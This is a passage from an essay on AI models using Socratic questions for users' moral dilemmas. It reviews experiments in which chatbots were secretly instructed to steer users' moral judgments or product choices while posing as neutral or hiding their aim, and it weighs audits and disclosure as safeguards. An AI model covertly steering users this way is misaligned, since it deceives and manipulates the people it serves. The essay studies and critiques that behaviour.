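| Is he still keeping the accounts? | Has he said what he plans to do about it? |
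| If he took more next month, how would you feel about having known? | If he went to prison, how would you feel about having told? |
| What do you think you should do? | What do you think you should do? |

None of these questions contains flattery or advice, or needs research to answer. Lara's requirement that the assistant take no side on substantive values would not obviously rule out any of them. But Ruth would spend one conversation thinking about the hospice and the other about Martin, and would probably feel both times that she had reached her own conclusion. Neither set includes a question about what would happen if she gave him a month to confess, so both might steer her away from what could be her best option.

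### Sir Humphrey's poll

The closest real test of paired questions is an Ipsos poll based on an episode of the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*. In the episode, the civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby shows a colleague how two sets of questions can produce opposite poll results on bringing back national service. *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters* describes how Ipsos put his questions to 2,158 British adults in February 2024, giving each set to half of them.

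Ipsos' *Yes, Prime Minister* (2024) put different questions to two groups before asking both about national service. The first group answered questions about youth unemployment, teenage crime, discipline in schools and whether young people would welcome some authority. The second answered questions about the danger of war, the growth of armaments and the danger of giving young people guns. According to the tables, 45 percent of the first group then favoured national service and 38 percent opposed it. In the second group, 34 percent favoured it and 48 percent opposed it.

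So each set of questions put a different side ahead, but the two groups differed by only about ten points, and most people would presumably have answered the same way after either set. The last question also differed. One group was asked if they were "in favour of" national service and the other if they would "oppose" it, which may explain part of the gap because some people tend to say yes to whatever a question proposes. Unlike Sir Humphrey, a chatbot could fit its questions to each person's answers, but nobody seems to have tested how much more that would sway people on a moral dilemma.

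### Who notices a biased question?

Swann and colleagues played 155 students taped interviews with four women. The interviewer asked each woman one set of questions meant to draw out extroversion, such as what she would do to liven up a party, and another meant to draw out introversion, such as when she had felt left out of a group. The women gave examples of both, as most people can. Students who heard the questions and answers rated the women 5.25 out of 7 for extroversion after the first kind of interview and 3.66 after the second.

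Students who heard only the questions could tell that the questions were biased. Students who also heard the answers rated the questions as no more biased than did students who had heard no tape. Swann and colleagues suggest that once people have answers, they stop paying attention to the questions that produced them.

These students were listeners, so the experiment doesn't show whether the person answering notices the steering. But it suggests that steering would be hard to catch by reading transcripts. A reviewer might see Ruth talk at length about the patients and conclude that she cares most about them, when she was only answering the model's questions about them.

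### A coach with a hidden aim

The most direct test of covert moral steering is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues. They recruited 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly students in their early twenties. Each person rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and a manager promoting a relative who performs badly.

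After rating each act, the participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. They spoke aloud, and the chatbot replied in text. They discussed the act itself for four of the acts and something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, for the other four.

The system prompt for the moral conversations described the model as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5, without revealing the direction. To make people stricter, the model was to bring up things like lasting harm, the duties of a role and alternatives the person in the story had neglected. To make them more lenient, it was to bring up motives, pressure and whether the harm could be undone. The prompt instructed it to present these "through questions and comparisons, without judging the user", and to end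 every reply with a question.

In the case of the ruler, for example, it might have asked one person what the rest of the class learned from watching, and another how often the teacher had already tried to wake the student. (These two questions are invented.)

| Average rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed toward strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
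| Pushed toward leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The table covers the 47 people who rated the acts again two weeks later. Only 26 of them had given any rating low enough for the model to push up. Ratings rose by about a point and a quarter when the model pushed for strictness and fell by half a point when it pushed for leniency. The ratings had not moved back two weeks later.

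The model had much less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Their answers shifted slightly overall right after the conversations, but the shift was gone two weeks later. Teng and colleagues point out that the prompt targeted ratings of immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgment.

### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The model always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where ratings tend to move anyway. Someone who gives the teacher an 8 may just have been in a strict mood, and will probably give a slightly lower number next time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warn that when a chatbot nearly always argues against people's first answers, as theirs also did, the change from before to after does not measure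 persuasion alone.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the acts people hadn't discussed according to whether they were first rated above or below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the model targeted moved in both directions. The immediate effect therefore seems real, although the result for leniency was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

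The two-week result is less secure. Ratings that the model had already lowered stayed about the same, which Teng and colleagues take as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But over the same two weeks, high ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed also fell significantly without any persuasion, and they may have been falling toward the level the persuaded ratings had already reached. Comparing the total change in high ratings over the two weeks with and without persuasion would settle the question, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

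A separate overall comparison did show a difference after two weeks (p = 0.043). However, for acts that people had discussed, movement toward the middle counted as persuasion, while for the other acts, rises and falls cancelled out. Regression to the mean would therefore have made the model look more persuasive than it was.

### The effect sizes

The paper reports very large effects, which it gives as Cohen's d. When the same people give two ratings, d is usually the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. It can also be calculated from the test statistic t and the number of people n:

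d = t ÷ √n

For the overall comparison right after the conversations, t was 3.514 with 51 people, so d should be 3.514 ÷ √51 = 0.49, but the paper gives 0.181. Two weeks later, t was 2.081 with 45 people, so d should be 0.31, but the paper gives 0.413.

The figures for each direction look wrong in a similar way. For strictness, the average rise was 1.25 points and the reported d is 1.576. With 26 people, a d that large would give a t of about 8 and a p-value far below the 0.001 in the paper. But if 1.576 is the standard deviation of the changes, d is 1.25 ÷ 1.576 = 0.79 and t is about 4, which fits the reported p-value. The other three figures fit the same explanation.

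| The 26 people pushed both ways | Average change | Reported d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness, right after | 1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Strictness, two weeks later | 1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| Leniency, right after | 0.39 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| Leniency, two weeks later | 0.53 | 1.038 | 0.51 |

These effects are still substantial for a few five-minute conversations. The paper also reports that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but this apparent growth probably resulted from the same mistake. The spread of people's changes grew, while the recalculated effects shrank slightly. Among all 47 people, the effect of the push toward leniency stayed about the same (0.61, then 0.64). No change between the second and third ratings was statistically significant.

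### Questions, arguments or just thinking?

The study can't show that the questions steered people. The prompt also told the model to offer principles, comparisons and a few extra considerations, and people may have responded to those. Because the control conversations were about things like pets, we also can't tell how much people would have changed their views after discussing the teacher and the ruler for five minutes with an even-handed partner. A better design would add a model that only asked slanted questions and another that asked balanced ones.

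Because people rated both chatbots as about equally likable and convincing, the paper concludes that they were unaware of the influence. These ratings are weak evidence, since nobody asked people whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds. It is also unclear what people meant when they rated a conversation about cats as convincing.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people notice a chatbot steering them. In their experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, most of them with a chatbot's help. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books for promotion. When they told the model to promote these books, 61.2 percent of people chose one. When they also told it to hide what it was doing, 40.7 percent did, about twice the rate expected by chance, and only 14.6 percent reported noticing any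 bias. The model recommended books rather than asking moral questions, but the result is evidence that people can miss steering in a conversation.

### Eight weeks of stealth

Steering may be weaker in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open attempt at persuasion.

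The covert version had few opportunities to steer its users. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40 percent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots but less so about a Socratic assistant, whose users come to discuss the decision it might influence.

In a smaller but more relevant experiment within the same project, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions 0.168 standard deviations further in its direction than the balanced one, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. Slant therefore had a modest but lasting effect on people who were already discussing the subject. However, the slant was in what the chatbot told them, and slanted questions might have a larger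 or smaller effect.

### Telling people the aim

A company could tell users what the model is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any label, the chatbot moved people 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying it was AI made no difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, the shift halved to 6.3 points.

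Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. On this evidence, that rule won't protect users from being steered.

A more general warning may work about as well as full disclosure. Orchinik and Rand told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's political views by 48 percent. In one of the two experiments, also telling some people which way the model would argue made no detectable difference.

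But warnings don't always help. Salvi and colleagues told some people that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored". Of these people, 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning. Perhaps people object to a campaign trying to change their politics but not to a sponsored book that looks good.

None of these studies tested a model that steered through questions. A warning might work less well against such a model, because users can reject the claims of an argument they distrust, but with a question they still have to work out what it left out. Disclosure also requires the company to know about the bias and be honest about it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with a model shifted people's opinions even when it had no instructions to persuade, so there would have been no aim to disclose.

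### Asking for the other side

A developer could have the model write the strongest questions for each verdict and ask some from both sets. Ruth would then get the question about the accounts and the one about Martin's plans. She could also ask the model what it would have asked to persuade someone of the other verdict. People tend to follow a model's open advice, but they can see what it recommends. Showing Ruth both sets of questions would let her see just as clearly which verdict each question favors.

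This safeguard seems sensible, but nobody appears to have tested it on moral questions. Asking the same number of questions for each side doesn't guarantee balance, since one vivid question about prison could outweigh three dull ones about accounting. The developer also has to decide which options count as sides, and a model that prepared questions only for reporting and for silence would still miss the option of a month's grace.

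The model could choose at random which side to begin with. In a second experiment by Swann and colleagues, listeners who believed the interviewer had drawn the questions from a fishbowl stopped treating them as evidence about the woman being interviewed. But they were still misled if they heard the woman's answers. Random selection may therefore remove the impression that the questioner knows something, but not the effect of half an hour spent talking about one side.

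### Checking where people end up

Steering that can't be detected in one conversation may be detectable across thousands. A company could ask users for their view of a problem before and after they discuss it with the model, and check whether people on one side change their minds more often than people on the other. It would also need a comparison group that thought about the same problem without the model.

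Auditors who looked only at the average would miss a model like Teng's. Suppose 100 people start at 8, 100 start at 2, and the model moves everyone two points toward the middle. The average stays at 5. Auditors would have to look separately at people with different starting views. Even then, a move toward the middle wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the model, since the Socratic dialogue in *Beyond argumentation* had a similar effect.

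A shift in one direction isn't proof of steering either, because good reflection can favour one side. Auditors therefore need some idea of how far people's views should move. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* suggests comparing a model's influence with that of a *deliberative poll*, in which randomly chosen citizens with differing views give their opinions on an issue before and after an organized discussion. James Fishkin developed these polls at Stanford in the 1980s, and organizers have held more than 150 in 50 countries. If citizens become slightly more favourable to a policy after discussing it, but a chatbot's users become much less favourable, the company that runs the chatbot should find out why.

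This is a good standard for public questions such as assisted dying, though a group of citizens can be wrong too. It would be much less useful for Ruth, because nobody will gather a random sample of the public to discuss Martin.

Auditors could also read the questions. Sir Humphrey's trick depended on hiding the earlier questions, and Ipsos notes that British Polling Council rules now require pollsters to publish all the relevant ones in the order they asked them. A chatbot asks everyone something different, so its developer would have to publish the system prompt and, with users' permission, let outside auditors read a sample of conversations. Swann's results suggest that the auditors should first read the questions with the answers hidden. They would also need to compare many users with similar problems, because either column of questions for Ruth could look fair on its own.

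## When should a model ask, and when should it answer?

Suppose a model has asked Ruth fair questions about both the hospice and Martin, and she replies, "I've thought about all that. What would you do?" The system prompt sketched earlier instructs the model to say that the decision is hers and return to her reasons. Many people would find that maddening. They soon stop confiding in a friend who answers every request for an opinion with another question.

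### Where questions fail

A student might write to a chatbot that her flatmate has swallowed a lot of tablets and made her promise not to tell anybody. The right reply is to tell her to call an ambulance now, and the only questions worth asking are practical ones, such as whether the flatmate is awake. This is true even though she faces the same conflict as Ruth, between a promise to a friend and the risk of serious harm, and Ana could think of excellent questions about how far the promise extends. Defenders of Socratic questioning can easily accept this, and the persona study recommends suspending the questions when a user may be at risk. It's harder to make sure that the model detects the risk, since people may not mention the tablets until their third message.

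Distress is a less clear-cut case, because a question that suits a calm person can be unkind to an upset one. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A user writes that the newscasters on TV can read their thoughts. OpenAI approves of a reply that gently asks whether the user has ever been thinking something that the newscasters didn't mention. Socrates might have asked for a counterexample in the same way. In a second version, the user adds that it is beginning to stress them out. OpenAI marks down the same reply for ignoring the distress. It prefers one that acknowledges the stress, suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and explains how to reach a crisis line.

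A model can't stop at every sign of unhappiness, though. Ruth felt sick about her secret before Ana asked her anything, and most people with a serious moral problem feel bad about it. Lind keeps emotions manageable by using fictional characters, but Ruth's friend is real. A reasonable test is whether the person can still use the questions. Ruth answers them, objects and changes her mind. Someone who only repeats that they are a terrible person probably needs kindness first.

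Questions can also make a clear wrong look like a matter of opinion. In another invented case, Dan manages a café and keeps the tips that customers leave for the waiters, who don't know how much comes in. He asks a chatbot whether this is wrong, given that he pays them fairly well. Replying "What do you think?" would suggest that keeping the tips might be acceptable. Cheng and colleagues found that people often take neutral replies as approval, so Dan could easily come away feeling less guilty than he should.

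A defender could reply that a better question, such as "Where do your customers think the money goes?", would let Dan see the problem for himself. Lara expects people to be more motivated by conclusions they have reached themselves, and that may be true of Dan if he has never thought about his customers. But this question guides him to the answer, and the waiters go unpaid while he works it out. He may also already know that it's wrong and be looking for permission.

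### Is it paternalistic to withhold a view?

*Paternalism* means interfering with people's choices for their own good. When Ruth asks what the model would do and it asks her to go back over her reasons instead, it treats her as if she would be better off without an answer. But she is an adult who has already done a lot of thinking. She might want to compare her conclusion with somebody else's, which is a good way to reflect.

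OpenAI warns against a similar mistake in the version of the Spec it published in October 2026. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines people's agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The passage is about following instructions in general, but it also applies to a Socratic assistant that decides Ruth "really" wants to reflect when she has asked for an opinion.

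Critics of moral advice make the opposite charge, that giving a verdict takes the decision away from the user. The experiments on moral advice give them some support, since people's judgments shifted substantially toward whatever ChatGPT recommended. But influencing someone who has asked for your opinion isn't paternalism, though it may still be bad for them, as a friend's advice may be.

Unrequested moral guidance is more open to the charge, and it can take the form of questions. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first responds with ethical questions for the user to consider. Some people will disagree, since cigarettes kill people other than the user, and a human consultant might well raise the subject. But the example shows why questions aren't automatically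 more respectful than answers, because the user wanted a plan and hadn't asked for moral guidance.

Consent can also make it acceptable for a model to withhold its opinion. If Ruth had begun by writing, "Don't tell me what you think, even if I ask", a model that held back would be respecting her choice. She could still change her mind, so if she later asked for its opinion, the model could remind her in one sentence of what she said and ask whether she wants to drop the rule.

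The best argument for withholding a view is that a popular model could push millions of people the same way, which is a concern about society more than about the user. Judges and civil servants keep quiet about politics for a related reason. The argument is strong for abortion, where people vote and campaign on their conclusions. It is weaker for Ruth's case, although a model that always leaned toward reporting friends would presumably lead more people to report them. A model that declines for this reason should say so instead of telling the user "only you can decide", which is true of every decision and doesn't explain why the model won't help.

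### Four policies and two cases

A developer could have the model only ask questions, ask first and give its view on request, give its view first and then ask, or let the user choose. These policies affect Dan and Ruth quite differently.

| Policy | Dan, who keeps the tips | Ruth, who promised to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | He may work it out, or take the lack of an answer as permission | She examines her rule but may never hear of an option she has missed |
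| Questions first, a view on request | He gets a straight answer if he insists, and the waiters wait a little longer | She works out her own reasons before she hears anybody else's |
| A view, then questions | He learns at once that it's wrong, and the questions can be about paying it back | She may adopt the model's view before she has formed one |
| The user's choice | He can choose questions because they are easier to dodge | She gets what she asks for, which may not be what helps her most |

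The model should give Dan its view first. A good reply would be, "Yes, it's wrong. Your customers left that money for the waiters, and you're keeping it without telling anyone. How much do you think you owe the waiters?" Dan can still argue, and the question gives him a way to start putting things right.

With Ruth, a model should ask questions first, then give its view if she wants it. It might tell her, "I'd lean toward giving Martin a month to confess, so that he has a chance to put things right himself. The weak point is that he still keeps the accounts. How would you know he'd stopped?" This answer includes a reason she can reject and an objection to the model's own suggestion. She might defer to the model anyway, but by then she has some views of her own to compare with its suggestion. Because training tends to favour complete answers, a model without instructions to ask first would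 probably give its view too early.

A model can also help a lot without giving a verdict. Ruth may want to know whether the law requires her to report a theft, or whether she has overlooked a course of action. A strict questions-only policy would withhold this information too, for no good reason. Park and colleagues' participants did better when they got information as well as questions, but they couldn't tell that the information had helped, which is a reason not to leave everything to the user's choice. Nobody seems to have compared all four policies on moral problems, so the case for treating Dan and Ruth differently rests mostly on argument.

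Somebody has to decide which questions have clear answers, and they may get it wrong. The designers of Lara and Deckers' imaginary nineteenth-century machine might have classed slavery as a question on which decent people differ, and had it ask slaveholders questions instead of telling them slavery was wrong. Other designers might have classed votes for women as obviously absurd. Today's developers can't be sure that their own list is better in every respect.

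When a model gives reasons for its answer, the user can more easily correct a mistake. Suppose Dan replies that the waiters voted to put the tips into a fund for staff who fall ill, and that he only looks after it. The first answer was then wrong about the facts, and he can see exactly where. A bare "yes, it's wrong" would have given him nothing to correct, and if the model had refused to answer, the fund might never have come up.

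### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's general aim has been fairly consistent. When it released an earlier version of the Spec in February 2025, it wrote that models should help users make "their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. To pursue this aim, the October 2025 version already mixes policies according to the case. When a user asks, "Should I break up with him?", the approved reply begins, "Only you can decide what's right for you". When a user feels like giving up on their friends, the approved reply offers the mild view that talking to nobody might leave them lonelier, then asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. When someone says they might kill themselves, the model should offer support and details of a crisis line.

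In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should approach questions objectively by default. It may take a particular perspective if a user or developer explicitly asks, but shouldn't take one because it guesses they would like to hear it.

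Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, sums this up by saying that the model can take a side when asked. Ruth's "What would you do?" is a slightly awkward case because she hasn't asked for any particular side. Asking for the best argument for loyalty is clearly a request for a perspective. Asking what the model would do may be one too, or the model may give an even-handed summary that leaves her no closer to a decision.

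The passages Mowshowitz quotes are more helpful on the questions themselves. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it later, so the model can raise that possibility and help them reflect. But it mustn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have made. This is close to a definition of open questioning. A model that predicts Ruth will report Martin should still ask as if she might not.

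Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. His criticism seems fair for the angry email, since few people object to a reminder to cool off. He also regrets that OpenAI removed a section on being curious, which it had classed as style guidance. But curiosity also affects the substance of questioning, because a model that isn't trying to find out what Ruth thinks will ask her questions from a list. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so we can't infer from any of this how they behave.

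Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for Claude, emphasizing character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and it may politely decline to share one if asked. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values, as with abortion. Anthropic also warns Claude against being deliberately vague to avoid controversy.

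Under that distinction, a model would answer Dan plainly and show more restraint with Ruth, much as in the table. But Ruth's problem isn't a hot-button issue. She has no opponents to offend, and refusing to share a view would do little to protect her.

Both companies also address dependence. Anthropic accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, though someone else may. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while encouraging them to find support from other people too. OpenAI, in its October 2025 Spec, likewise wants the model to support users' ties to other people and help them build their own tools without "making decisions for them". Anthropic's test is sensible for moral advice too. Ruth probably wouldn't mind having relied on a model to explain the law, but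 she might mind finding, a year later, that she had asked it about every quarrel with a friend.

### A button for questions

Since 2025, the main chatbots have let users choose a mode in which the chatbot asks questions and works through a problem in steps, instead of giving the solution as it normally would. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April of that year and opened it to other Claude users in August. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August.

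At launch, users turned on these modes themselves by picking "Study and learn" from ChatGPT's tools, Guided Learning in Gemini, or the Learning style in Claude. They could turn them off just as easily. OpenAI built study mode from system instructions, like the prompts discussed earlier, rather than training a separate model. The companies designed all three modes for schoolwork, so someone with a moral problem would have to think of using one for that.

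None of the three companies seems to have published figures on how many people turn the modes on or how long they leave them on. These figures would be useful because a student who is stuck at midnight has the strongest reason to switch to ordinary answers, at the point when the questions might teach the most.

A stricter design requires users to do some of the work before they see the answer. The Hostos Academic Learning Center, at a community college in New York, has written instructions for a tutor that normally withholds final results. To see one, students must type exactly "reveal answer" or "final answer", and they must already have passed at least two small checks on that problem, with none left unanswered. The settings block full solutions for the first three turns. A student who asks for the answer directly has to pass an extra check.

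This is reasonable for algebra, but it would be a bad approach to moral questions. Ruth's answers can't be correct the way a line of algebra can, so the model would be withholding its view until she said things it agreed with. A looser version might work. The model could ask Ruth for a provisional view and the best objection to it, then give its own opinion if she still wants it. She would then have done some of the reasoning herself without being graded on it.

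### Would more friction make better thinkers?

Teachers often describe these designs as adding *friction*, meaning effort that a tool could have spared the user. *Why we need generative friction in student-AI interaction*, from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that tools that minimize the effort of getting a polished answer undermine work such as questioning assumptions and revising claims. People need to do that work to reflect on anything, including moral questions, so it seems that a moral adviser should add a little friction.

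In *Not by Friction Alone* (September 2026), the philosopher Lily Abadal considers two ways to protect students' learning from AI. One is a chatbot that refuses to hand over answers. The other is teaching students to ask an ordinary chatbot for criticism, for example by having it play their harshest adversary. She thinks both can be useful but that even together they won't be enough.

Abadal's first objection is that the people who most need a Socratic chatbot are the least likely to use it. Socrates annoyed the Athenians so much that they killed him, and students who find a chatbot's questions annoying can easily avoid them. Grading the conversation wouldn't solve the problem, because students could have another chatbot write their replies. Abadal is certain that some have already done this.

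This is a strong objection to relying on friction in schools, and it also applies to any design that lets users choose whether to be questioned. Dan is unlikely to press a button marked "question me". The objection is weaker against a model that questions people by default and answers on request, because users don't have to seek out the questions. They may still leave if the questions annoy them. Electronic Book Review's *Does Education Really Require the F-Word?* suggests that students are likely to chafe at friction that is useful to their teachers but doesn't seem to empower them. Ruth has a decision to make, so she can see the point of a hard question more easily than a student who only wants to finish an essay.

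Abadal's second objection is more fundamental. She asks why a teacher would assign a conversation with a chatbot when students could talk to a classmate. The likely answer is convenience, since classmates aren't always available and can be moody. But she thinks that dealing with such inconveniences is how people learn patience, humility and civility. Talking to a chatbot might therefore form someone intellectually, but it doesn't form them morally, because moral formation means learning to live with other human beings.

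She is probably right that nobody learns patience from something that is always available. The children in Gasser's trial had to wait for one another, and the bankers had to hear a colleague out when they wanted to interrupt. A chatbot gives its users little practice at either. But her definition leaves out a good deal that most people would call moral improvement, such as realizing from a novel read alone that you have treated a friend unfairly. Ruth's discovery that she can't keep every promise is a moral improvement too, whoever asked the question, even if it doesn't make her more patient.

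The comparison with a classmate also assumes that a classmate is available. Ruth has promised to tell nobody, so she can't discuss Martin with most of the people she knows without breaking her word or disguising the story, as she did with Ana. For her, the alternative to a chatbot may be thinking alone. A model could still act on Abadal's point by asking Ruth whether she could talk to Martin, who already knows the secret and is the person she most needs to be honest with.
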